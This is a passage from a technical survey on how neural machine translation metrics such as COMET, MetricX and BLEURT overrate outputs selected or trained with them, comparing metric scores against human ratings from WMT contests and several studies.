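Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, distinguish direct interference, where a metric selects the outputs, from indirect interference, where it influences the model through training. They found indirect interference weaker. For English-Chinese, training on data filtered by CometKiwi raised scores on all nine of their evaluation metrics, including BLEU and chrF, whereas MBR decoding with COMET lowered scores on three. But filtering existing translations is a mild form of training on a metric, and neither the hotel review nor Yang and colleagues' repetitive outputs fit the finding that indirect interference is weaker.

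### Newer metrics and newer systems

Universal translations are a problem for recent metrics too. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used recent QE metrics as the reward in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. In some language directions, the model learned to repeat the source sentence. In one of their examples, xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100 when the task was to translate into Chinese. Copying scores lower with a reference-based metric. COMET, for instance, heavily penalized copied source sentences in Amrhein and Sennrich's tests.

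Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in a way that resembles Yan and colleagues' likelihood term. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Otherwise the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times an F1 score for how well the words of the source and the translation match, which penalises both omissions and additions. Copying words from the source exploited this new reward, because copied words match perfectly, so Liu and colleagues had to add a filter for text that mixes languages.

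*Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition system that combines training on a metric with selection. Guttmann and colleagues sampled 64 translations for each of 10,000 English documents, ranked them by MBR decoding with COMET, and used the first, 32nd and last for CPO. Scores on three QE metrics improved after this training. The system then selected from 128 new candidates with CometKiwi and xCOMET, which raised the xCOMET score from 0.756 to 0.834 but improved scores on the other two metrics only slightly. Guttmann and colleagues warn that xCOMET is no longer a fair measure of the system. They also restored web addresses and emojis with hand-written rules, because neural metrics often miss errors in them.

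### Biases in the trained models

None of the studies that trained on MBR outputs measured whether the model had acquired the metric's bias toward certain lengths or common words, or its low sensitivity to wrong numbers and names. They report average scores on several metrics instead.

Yang and colleagues mention that one of their French-English models wrote too much after preference training. Its BLEU score fell from 44.2 to 27.3 and its COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4, but its BLEURT score fell only from 76.9 to 76.4. They do not report the output lengths or whether BLEURT had preferred the longer samples, so the cause could be the training method rather than the metric.

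The missing measurements would take little effort. Running Müller and Sennrich's comparisons and Amrhein and Sennrich's automatic checks before and after training would show which biases the model had learned.

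## Gemini translations chosen by one metric or by many

Training on two metrics together kept the English-German model from repeating its hotel review, because one metric gave low scores to what the other overrated. Kovacs and colleagues applied the same idea to selecting translations. They sampled translations from Google's large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with single metrics and with combinations. Human raters found that translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, but that translations chosen with a combination were better.

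The study drew 128 samples for each source sentence and used twelve reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and five QE metrics for QE decoding. Because every sample serves as both candidate and pseudo-reference, MBR decoding takes 16,384 runs of each metric per sentence, while QE decoding takes 128.

The seventeen metrics belong to a few families. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF form one. The COMET family is the largest and includes xCOMET, the reference-free CometKiwi, and versions for African and Indian languages. MetricX has a reference-based and a reference-free version. Metrics in the same neural family tend to share training data, an underlying language model, or both, so they probably share faults too.

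### Each metric preferred its own selections

MBR decoding with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by 58%, from 1.58 to 0.656, but worsened chrF, where higher is better, from 57.2 to 50.3. Each metric gave better scores to the translations selected with it, and so did related metrics.

MetricX and chrF therefore gave conflicting results, and neither showed whether the selection had helped. The MetricX score was bound to improve because MetricX had chosen the translations. chrF gives low scores to unusual wording whether it is good or bad. In the 2021 experiment with BLEURT, overlap scores also dropped sharply, but translators still found fewer errors.

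The MetricX score can at least be compared with human ratings, because it predicts the amount of error on the same scale as MQM. A drop of 0.92 per segment would mean about 370 fewer minor errors in 400 segments, or about 74 fewer major ones. Anyone marking errors should notice an improvement of that size.

### What the raters found

Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. Despite the predicted improvement, translations selected with a single metric did not generally have fewer errors than those from greedy decoding, and in some language pairs they had significantly more.

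The neural metrics overestimated the quality of these translations, even those selected with a different neural metric. COMET and MetricX come from different companies, but an evaluator who selects translations with one and checks them with the other can still report an improvement that human raters do not see.

Only one rater marked each segment, so a strict or lenient rater affects the results more than if three ratings were averaged, and a small real improvement is easier to miss. Single-metric selection may therefore have helped slightly in some language pairs. But an improvement as large as MetricX predicted would be hard to miss in 400 segments, and rater noise is unlikely to explain the selections that were significantly worse.

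### Better English, wrong meaning

The MQM ratings also separate accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar. Selection often improved fluency while making accuracy worse.

In one of the study's examples, the selected translation rendered a Chinese phrase meaning "not yet" as a statement that the speakers "don't have it in stock". The most common Chinese expression for "not yet", *hái méiyǒu*, can also mean "still don't have", which may explain why the model introduced the idea of possession, but nothing in "not yet" supports the mention of stock.

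A rater who looked only at the English would have no reason to mark the wrong translation, since it is grammatical, is more specific than "not yet", and sounds like something a shop assistant would write. But one who knows Chinese would mark a mistranslation, and if it counts as major, its 5 points cancel out the benefit of removing five minor fluency errors elsewhere.

Accuracy errors are harder for metrics to detect than fluency errors, which are visible in the hypothesis itself. To detect an accuracy error, a metric must compare the hypothesis with another text. In MBR decoding, it uses a set of pseudo-references, some of which may contain the same error or be too vague to contradict it. A QE metric compares the hypothesis with the source, but it has to interpret the source correctly.

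The wrong years and names in translations selected with COMET were the same kind of failure, and the Gemini ratings suggest that the problem extends to the general meaning of a sentence.

### Averaging ranks

Scores from different metrics have to be made comparable before they can be combined. A score of 1 is good on MetricX but terrible on chrF, and a one-point difference means something different on each. Kovacs and colleagues therefore used ranks instead of scores. They ranked all the candidates by each metric, using average scores against the pseudo-references for metrics that need a reference, and chose the candidate with the best average rank.

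The following invented example has four candidates and three metrics, with each candidate's rank in brackets.

| Candidate | MetricX error | chrF | BLEURT | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 0.4 (1) | 38 (4) | 74 (3) | 2.67 |
| Good on all three | 0.7 (2) | 55 (2) | 76 (2) | **2.00** |
| Literal | 1.1 (3) | 58 (1) | 71 (4) | 2.67 |
| Unusual wording | 1.9 (4) | 49 (3) | 78 (1) | 2.67 |

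Each metric alone would select a different candidate. The average selects the one that all three metrics rank second.

Using ranks also limits how much one metric can distort the selection. If the MetricX error of the fluent but wrong candidate fell from 0.4 to zero, its rank would still be 1 and the result would not change. With 128 candidates and twelve metrics, a text that one metric ranks first and the other eleven rank last has an average rank of about 117. The hotel review would not be selected unless several metrics overrated it.

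This protection has a drawback, because ranks discard the size of a difference. When a metric heavily penalizes a candidate for a serious error, the candidate may drop no more ranks than it would under a small penalty if the next candidate is only slightly better. Rank averaging works best when the metrics are individually unreliable and poorly when one of them detects something important that the others miss.

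### Filtering before MBR decoding

Kovacs and colleagues also combined metrics in two steps. They first filtered the pool with one or more QE metrics, then used MBR decoding to choose among the remaining translations. Eikema and Aziz had filtered candidates with a fast metric to save time. Here the two steps also make different comparisons, since a QE metric compares each candidate with the source, while MBR decoding compares the remaining candidates with one another.

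An overrated translation can pass the filter, but to be selected it must still resemble the other translations that passed. The filter also removes some bad samples that would otherwise have been candidates. If it keeps 32 of the 128 samples and only those serve as pseudo-references, the second step needs 1,024 runs of each metric instead of 16,384.

If a QE metric consistently scores fluent translations above accurate ones, the 32 translations left after filtering will be mostly fluent, and a mistake found in a minority of the original 128 may be common among them. MBR decoding would then treat the mistake as the consensus. Filtering with several QE metrics from different families should reduce this risk.

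### The combination that beat greedy decoding

In the human evaluation, the combination that did best against greedy decoding was what Kovacs and colleagues call "rankAvg:noNC". It averages ranks and leaves out metrics whose licences forbid commercial use, such as xCOMET and CometKiwi. Raters found fewer errors in its selections than in greedy outputs (*p* < 0.001). Testing many systems is unlikely to explain the result, since the *p*-value would stay below 0.02 even after a correction for twenty comparisons.

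This combination leaves out some metrics because of their licences, so its make-up has little to do with accuracy. The omissions may have helped by accident. Every metric has equal weight, so a family with many metrics has more influence. Leaving out xCOMET and CometKiwi removed several metrics from the COMET family, which gave the remaining metrics, including overlap metrics, more weight.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics' biases partly cancel out. Some known biases are indeed opposed. For example, chrF-2 tends to favour longer translations, while recent trained metrics tend to favour shorter ones. BLEU also penalises a wrong number more than a wrong noun, while COMET does the reverse.

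Cancellation depends on how independent the faults are. Suppose each of *k* metrics makes errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*. The average of the *k* scores then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

If *c* is zero, averaging twelve metrics reduces the typical error to 29% of σ. If *c* is 0.5, the typical error is still 74% of σ, and adding more metrics can't bring it below 71%. The formula is for scores rather than ranks, but in both cases averaging doesn't reduce an error that every metric makes, so adding a fifth version of COMET helps much less than adding the first overlap metric.

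Sakai and colleagues split the MBR objective into four weighted terms and varied the weights in twelve translation scenarios. Different utility metrics emphasised different criteria, as they must for their biases to cancel. But the overall effect of MBR decoding followed a broadly similar pattern with every metric, so the metrics may have a good deal in common.

The combination may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. A translation that twelve metrics rank highly cannot be very unusual, because the overlap metrics would give an unusual one a low score. Averaging may therefore keep the selection closer to the greedy output and avoid the worst mistakes of single-metric selection, without any bias cancelling another. To separate the two explanations, one could compare the combination with a single metric restricted to translations equally close to the greedy output. However, staying close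 to the greedy output does not by itself make a translation better than it, so the combination must also have captured some information about quality.

### Why BLEURT had done better in 2021

In the 2021 ratings by Freitag and colleagues, English-German translations chosen by a single metric beat those from beam search. Kovacs and colleagues, who include Freitag, offer two explanations for the difference: translation models have improved, which makes the baseline harder to beat, and the earlier study covered only news.

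A rough calculation shows how a better baseline could reverse the result. Suppose that quality and metric scores are normally distributed within a pool, with a correlation of ρ between them, and that σ now stands for the spread of quality among the samples. Choosing the best-scoring of *N* samples then improves on the average sample by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

where *m*_N is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, about 2.6 for 128 samples. Greedy decoding also tends to beat the average sample. If its lead is half of σ, selection wins only when ρ is above 0.19. If its lead is a full σ, ρ has to be above 0.39. Better models could therefore hurt selection in two ways, by increasing the lead of greedy decoding and by producing candidates so similar in quality that the metric can no longer rank them.

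Several earlier results fit this account. BLEURT's improvement in 2021 was not significant in German-English, where beam search already made few errors. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, MBR decoding with COMET clearly beat beam search only with the small models. The smaller model from the BLEURT study is an exception, because selection made its translations worse. Selection works only if the model can produce decent samples, so the benefit may be largest for mid-quality models.

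Domain is also a plausible explanation, because the ratings used to train metrics came largely from news translation for many years, so a metric may be less reliable on other text. A two-word reply such as "not yet" also gives a metric far less to compare than a full news sentence does. But domain cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2021 YiSi failed on the same English-German news sentences on which BLEURT succeeded.

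The choice of metric may therefore matter as much as the model or the text. Kovacs and colleagues' raters did not judge translations selected with BLEURT, so their study does not show that BLEURT would have failed on Gemini. The two experiments also differ in pool size, in the kind of model, and in whether the baseline was beam search or greedy decoding. Translating the 2021 news test with Gemini and having raters compare the translations selected by BLEURT and by MetricX would at least separate the effect of the model from that of the metric. Kovacs and colleagues have released their dataset, which makes such a test easier to build.

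### Evidence from newer models

The study tested only Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now an old model, but later competition results are consistent with its findings. At WMT 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B used MBR decoding with COMET and came first in every language pair in an automatic ranking that also used COMET. In the human evaluation, it won eight language pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine. Tower was still a very good system, but the automatic ranking had exaggerated its lead.

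Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well QE metrics choose among the outputs of recent systems. They used about 200 paragraph-length English texts in each of two translation directions. For each text, they randomly selected eight translations from up to 18 systems in the 2025 competition, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Human raters had scored every translation from 0 to 100. They compared the metrics with language models used as judges to pick the better of two translations at a time.

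Each judge compared every pair of translations twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. Eight translations required 56 comparisons. A translation gained a point for each win and lost one for each loss, and the one with the highest total was selected. MBR decoding also compares every candidate with every other, but it measures how similar two translations are, while the judge picks the better one.

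The table shows each method's Kendall correlation with the human ranking, multiplied by 100, and how often the method picked the translation that humans rated best. Picking at random would find that translation about 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Correlation, Chinese | Best picked, Chinese | Correlation, Russian | Best picked, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash as judge | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
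| GPT-5.4 as judge | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24 (XXL) | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-23 (XL) | 1.6 | 15.7% | 4.9 | 16.0% |
| MetricX-23 QE (L) | −2.8 | 15.7% | 0.2 | 16.5% |

The best QE metric, a larger CometKiwi, reached a correlation of only 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. If there were no ties, 5.2 would mean ordering 52.6% of pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the metrics "completely fail" at this task. Their Russian results support that well, since the Gemini judge found the best translation for 72 texts and MetricX-24 for 35. For Chinese, the judge found the best translation only slightly more often, for 40 texts against 36, although it ranked the whole set much better.

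These results make the better-baseline explanation more credible. When all the candidates are good, a QE metric is poor at identifying the best one, and selecting with it is close to choosing at random. But Wu and colleagues' pools mixed the outputs of many systems, whereas Kovacs and colleagues sampled from one. Some of the translations in Wu and colleagues' pools may also have already been selected with a QE metric, in which case a high score on that metric would be weaker evidence of their quality.

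The weakness may also be specific to scoring without a reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that language models did well at ranking whole systems, but that standard metrics given a human reference were better at scoring individual segments. MBR decoding falls between scoring with a human reference and scoring with none, because the translation model writes the references that the metric uses.

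A language model used as a judge can be biased. Although the prompt told the judges to ignore the order and length of the translations, swapping the order changed the Gemini judge's verdict for 13.5% of Chinese pairs and 10.3% of Russian ones. Averaging both orders removes a preference for position but not one for length, and an earlier Gemini model tended to favour the longer of two equally good translations. In their competition entry, Wu and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash to choose between its own translations and those of GPT-5.4, so a preference for its own style could also have affected the result.

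## Checking the result with a different metric

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often check an MBR system with a metric other than the one used for selection. This check is less informative when the two metrics are similar. In the Gemini experiment, for example, metrics also gave higher scores to outputs selected with related metrics.

Pombal and colleagues call the underlying problem metric interference. An ordinary evaluation computes

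$$\hat q = M(x,\,h(x),\,r)$$

where *M* is the evaluation metric, *x* the source, *h(x)* the system's translation and *r* a human reference. Interference occurs when a metric *M′* has already influenced the translation, through selection or training:

$$\hat q = M(x,\,h(x;M'),\,r)$$

The evaluation metric *M′* can be the selection metric *M* itself or another metric that shares its faults. A developer who selects with COMET and evaluates with BLEURT avoids using the same metric for both, but BLEURT may still share COMET's faults.

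### COMET up, chrF down

To measure the effect, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a language model that Unbabel built for translation. They used epsilon sampling to draw 20 candidates for each segment of the 2023 WMT test set, then selected one with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The table gives the English-Chinese results, where lower MetricX scores are better.

| Output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
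|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | **43.45** | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | **44.34** | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |

Selecting with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. In ordinary comparisons, a gain of more than one point means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues expect that figure to be too high here. MetricX also showed an improvement, but chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT fell slightly.

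In the other three directions (English-German, German-English and Chinese-English), selecting with COMET raised scores on all the neural metrics and lowered them on both overlap metrics. Without human ratings of these translations, we cannot tell which group of metrics is right.

A larger pool did not widen the disagreement between the metrics. With 50 English-Chinese candidates, selecting with COMET gave a COMET score of 88.72 and a chrF score of 40.35, both higher than with 20. Selecting with BLEU did not raise the BLEU score above that of greedy decoding with a pool of 20, but it did with 50, reaching 45.49. The pool of 20 may therefore have been too small for the overlap metrics.

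### A third of the sentences

Average scores don't show whether selection changed every translation a little or some of them a lot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared two ways of improving on the greedy outputs of Tower-v2-7B. One used greedy decoding with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower, without selection by a metric. The other kept the smaller model and selected translations with COMET.

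When the larger model replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With COMET selection, they moved in the same direction for about 63% and in opposite directions for about 33%, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling. The average scores therefore conflict because of a minority of translations. COMET also rose by almost 2 points on average where the chrF score stayed the same.

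Metrics often disagree about translations that none of them selected, so disagreement alone is not a warning sign. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) ranked the competing translations of each paragraph by five metrics and divided each ranking into tenths. For 56% of the translations, the highest and lowest placements were at least four tenths apart. The more telling sign in the Tower experiment is that most of the disagreements favoured the metric that had made the selection.

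This could mean that COMET overrates the selected translations or that chrF underrates them. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against such translations, but they did not measure by how much. They did compare COMET with human scores for English-Chinese translations from the 2024 WMT contest. Relative to the human scores, COMET favoured the version of Tower that used COMET to select its translations, so at least part of the shift was over-fitting.

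### Why a related metric is misled too

Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than selecting with COMET did. The average COMET score fell by only 0.16 points while chrF fell by 4.3, so COMET was higher than expected from its usual relation to chrF.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that quality varies within a pool with variance σ_q², that each metric's score is quality plus an error of variance σ_e², and that the errors of the two metrics have a correlation of *c*. If everything is normally distributed and the errors are unrelated to quality, then selecting with one metric produces gains over the average sample in the proportions

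$$\underbrace{\sigma_q^2}_{\text{quality}}\;:\;\underbrace{\sigma_q^2+c\,\sigma_e^2}_{\text{off-target metric}}\;:\;\underbrace{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}_{\text{utility metric}}$$

If the two variances are equal and *c* is 0.5, a real gain of 1 point shows up as 1.5 points on the off-target metric and 2 points on the utility metric. The off-target metric shows the true gain only when *c* is zero. When *c* is negative, it understates the gain, and if the errors are large enough, it can even show a loss when quality has improved. This could happen with chrF if COMET overrates free wording and chrF underrates it.

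Overall correlation with the utility metric is not a reliable basis for choosing an off-target metric, because two metrics can correlate simply by both tracking quality. On the English-Chinese test set, COMET correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet selecting translations with COMET raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. The choice should depend on whether the metrics share errors, and measuring that requires human ratings.

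### Language models as utility metrics

Pombal and colleagues tried two language models that grade translations, instead of a trained metric, as utility metrics for Chinese-English. One was Prometheus 2, a newer version of the grader used in the chatbot experiment. The other was InstructScore, which scores a translation and explains its errors. Higher is better on all four measures.

| Output | chrF | COMET | Prometheus | InstructScore |
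|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 46.99 | 80.78 | **4.06** | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | **−4.86** |

Each judge gave a much better score to its own selections and a slightly better one to the other judge's. COMET and chrF scores both fell, and chrF fell more than it did when COMET made the selection. Selecting with a judge therefore inflates that judge's own scores, just as selecting with a trained metric does.

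This also weakens the chatbot result a little. GPT-4o judged the answers selected with Prometheus, and because both are language models, they may share some biases.

### Correcting the inflated scores

Since a single off-target metric is unreliable, Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the utility metric's scores instead. Their method, MINTADJUST, needs no human ratings. In their main experiment, the system under suspicion was the version of Tower-v2 that had used MBR decoding with COMET at WMT 2024, and the method worked as follows:

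1. Take translations from a system that did not select with COMET, in this case greedy outputs of Tower-v2.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from the other four scores.
4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with the four metrics, and use the forest to predict their COMET scores.
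5. Rank the systems by the predicted scores instead of the real ones.

Suppose a selected translation has a COMET score of 90, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics average 87 on COMET. MINTADJUST gives the translation a score of about 87 and treats the extra 3 points as interference.

Pombal and colleagues tested the corrected scores against human ratings for eleven language pairs. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly metric scores and human ratings favour one system over another. Each pair of systems contributes 1 − |*p*ʰ − *p*ᵐ|, where *p*ʰ and *p*ᵐ are the *p*-values for the human and metric preferences. This value is lowest when the metric scores strongly favour one system and the human ratings strongly favour the other. Every pair of systems included Tower, and the last column covers only its comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5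 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Scores used for ranking | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

COMET ranked Tower at least as accurately as any alternative metric an evaluator might have used, so following the usual advice to switch to xCOMET or MetricX would not have made the ranking more accurate here.

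MINTADJUST was the most accurate on average, but over all systems it beat uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Its advantage on strong systems was larger. More than half of that advantage came from one language pair, Japanese-Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.218 to 0.266. Even after the correction, the ranking for that pair mostly contradicted the human raters.

The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MINTADJUST reached 0.8512 over all systems. Rescaling the same metrics' segment scores and averaging them reached 0.8457, so most of the improvement did not depend on the correction. Pombal and colleagues compared these combinations on the same test data, which makes the best one look somewhat better than it would on new data.

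The method's more basic weakness is that selecting with COMET also inflates some of the metrics used to predict the COMET score. A translation that COMET, xCOMET and MetricX all overrate will get a high predicted score. Pombal and colleagues hoped that a varied set of metrics would dilute such errors, but using only overlap metrics, which share fewer faults with COMET, lowered accuracy to 0.6074. An evaluator must also know which metric was used for selection, and the test covered only one such metric and one system that used it.

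### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The WMT contests allow a broader comparison because the organisers rank systems automatically and then have people rate the best ones. In 2024, Tower topped the automatic ranking in every language pair. That ranking averaged MetricX and CometKiwi, neither of which was the exact metric Tower had used to select its translations.

In comparisons with the strong systems, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX had identical accuracies for eight of the eleven language pairs, presumably because all four scored Tower as clearly better. The raters largely agreed that it was better for English-Czech (where the four metrics had an accuracy of 0.996) and English-Russian (0.985), but not for English-Japanese (0.301). chrF's accuracies were almost the reverse, at 0.019, 0.036 and 0.699. It seems to have ranked Tower below the strong systems in all three pairs, which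 happened to be right for Japanese. A metric that gives the same ranking whether or not the selection helped is useless as a check, even if it is sometimes right.

For 2025 the organisers broadened AutoRank, the automatic ranking, to combine xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi with two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The ranking could still be biased towards MBR and QE decoding, as Kocmi and colleagues had warned, because trained metrics correlate strongly with one another and some teams had used the judges' grading method as a reward in training.

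The human evaluation covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, raters marked minor and major errors and then scored each segment from 0 to 100. For the other two, they used MQM. The table compares the ranks of selected systems among the 18 that raters judged for Japanese-Chinese, excluding the human translation.

| System | Selection by metrics | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
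| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | 3 | 1 |
| Algharb | MBR and QE | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 4 | None reported | 10 | 3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | None reported | 1 | 4 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 7 | 6 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 8 | 7 |
| Kaze-MT | QE | 4 | 9 |
| In2x | MBR | 2 | 10 (tied) |
| NTTSU | MBR | 9 | 14 |
| Yolu | MBR | 14 | 15 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 16 | 18 |

Of the seven systems that used MBR decoding, four ranked lower with the raters than in the automatic ranking and three ranked higher. Many systems in neighbouring places are statistically tied, but In2x's fall from second to tenth is too large to dismiss. Algharb rose, and it was also the raters' first choice for English-Chinese, where AutoRank had put it fourth among the systems they judged. MBR decoding therefore does not reliably inflate a system's automatic ranking relative to its human ranking.

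The most conspicuous gap between AutoRank and human ratings is for Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system whose developers did not report using MBR decoding. It came first in AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Among machine systems, raters scored it highest only for English-Korean, though they put it in the top five for 13 of those 15 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues mention "metric bias in MBR" when they discuss this gap in their conclusion, but they also report that the system was trained with xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards, which is a more likely explanation.

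The separate Japanese-Chinese scores show that some off-target metrics were more useful than others. In2x had the highest CometKiwi score of all 41 systems, and Laniqo, which had selected with CometKiwi, had the second highest. The GPT-4.1 judge came much closer to the raters, giving In2x only 77.7 and Laniqo 62.1, compared with 84.8 for Gemini. It was less useful for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which it scored above Gemini at 85.5, although raters found more errors in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations than in Gemini's.

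### Gaps with other causes

CommandA-WMT is an adapted version of Command A, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of metrics. Its developers trained it on preferences, had it reason step by step, and used MBR decoding with MetricX to choose among 20 candidates. Raters judged both versions in eight language pairs. The adapted version did better on AutoRank in all eight, and the raters preferred it in six, in some cases only slightly.

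Human raters confirmed a large gain for English-Czech, from 76.4 to 82.6. For Czech-German, they scored the adapted version slightly lower, at 85.6 against 86.8. The training also changed, so this comparison cannot show how much of either difference came from MBR decoding.

In English-Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6 while AutoRank improved considerably. The likely reason is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that the raters penalised heavily and quality estimation metrics tend to miss. CommandR7B, which the organisers only prompted to translate, scored 3.7, so a system could fail in this way without MBR decoding.

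Human ratings from the 2026 contest are also public. According to *In the Blind* (2026), they contain 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, enough to repeat these comparisons on newer models. Raters recorded the severity of each error but not its type, so the ratings alone cannot show whether selection again improved fluency while reducing accuracy.

### Inflated scores and real gains

A system can drop in the human ranking even if selection improved its translations, so the ranking alone is hard to interpret. Kaze-MT, described in Tan and Monz's *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (2025), sampled 512 translations of each paragraph from an unmodified Qwen2.5 model and chose the one with the best average rank on three QE metrics. Two of these came from the same families as metrics in AutoRank, though none was the exact version used there. Tan and Monz name interference and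 the general gap between metrics and human preferences as possible causes of the drop from fourth place to ninth. They had no human ratings of the model's unselected translations, so the contest does not show whether selection helped.

In a related experiment, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi to choose among 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English-Japanese segments for each model.

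| Model size | One random sample | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection helped every model, and it helped the smaller ones most. The baseline was a random sample, which is easier to beat than the greedy decoding a developer would normally use, so the gains over greedy decoding are probably smaller. The test covered only 50 segments, but gains of 10 to 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

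An evaluator relying on overlap metrics would have missed much of this. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ scores rose as the number of candidates increased to 16 to 32, then declined slightly. A smaller model with selection also never scored higher on these metrics than a larger one without it, whereas the annotators preferred the 7-billion-parameter model with selection to the 14-billion-parameter model without it.

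For English-Icelandic, the overlap metrics reflected translation quality better than the neural metrics did. Scores on all the neural metrics improved steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the selected translations often mixed Icelandic with unrelated languages such as Chinese. Neither CometKiwi, which was used to select the translations, nor the neural metrics used to check the result penalised this mixing.

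## BERTScore, BLEURT and attempts to clean the score matrix

Off-target metrics and corrected scores deal with over-fitting only after a system has chosen its translations. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it during selection by cleaning the matrix of pairwise scores that MBR decoding averages. They first used the same samples to measure how much each of five utility metrics over-fits, so BERTScore and BLEURT can be compared directly.

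### Five utility metrics on the same samples

Soetedjo and colleagues used epsilon sampling to draw 256 candidate German translations for each of 2,037 English sentences from the 2022 WMT test set. The candidates came from M2M100, a multilingual translation model with 418 million parameters. With each metric, they selected a translation by scoring the candidates against 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references. The baseline used the same kind of sampling without MBR decoding. The table shows the change from that baseline when MBR decoding used 256 pseudo-references.

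| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **+0.90** | +0.58 | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.78 | −0.51 |
| chrF | +0.09 | **+2.05** | +0.97 | +0.60 | +1.13 | +0.55 |
| BLEURT | −1.38 | −0.09 | **+7.36** | +2.04 | +0.86 | +1.23 |
| COMET | −0.50 | +0.55 | +3.34 | **+8.00** | +0.94 | +4.86 |
| BERTScore | +0.04 | +1.03 | +0.93 | −0.06 | **+1.92** | −0.12 |

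BERTScore's scores vary much less within a pool than BLEURT's, which may be partly why it seems to over-fit far less. Dividing each gain by the metric's standard deviation among the candidates gives a fairer comparison. Selecting with a metric raised its own score by 0.87 standard deviations for BLEURT, 0.82 for COMET, 0.54 for BERTScore, 0.24 for chrF and 0.10 for BLEU. Selecting with BLEURT raised COMET by only 0.21 standard deviations and lowered BLEU by 0.15.

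Translations selected with BERTScore did not score higher than those selected with chrF on any metric unlike both of them. The chrF selections scored higher on BLEU, BLEURT, COMET and CometKiwi, although some of the differences were tiny. The same was true for German-English. Like chrF, BERTScore only measures similarity, so it rewards typical wording.

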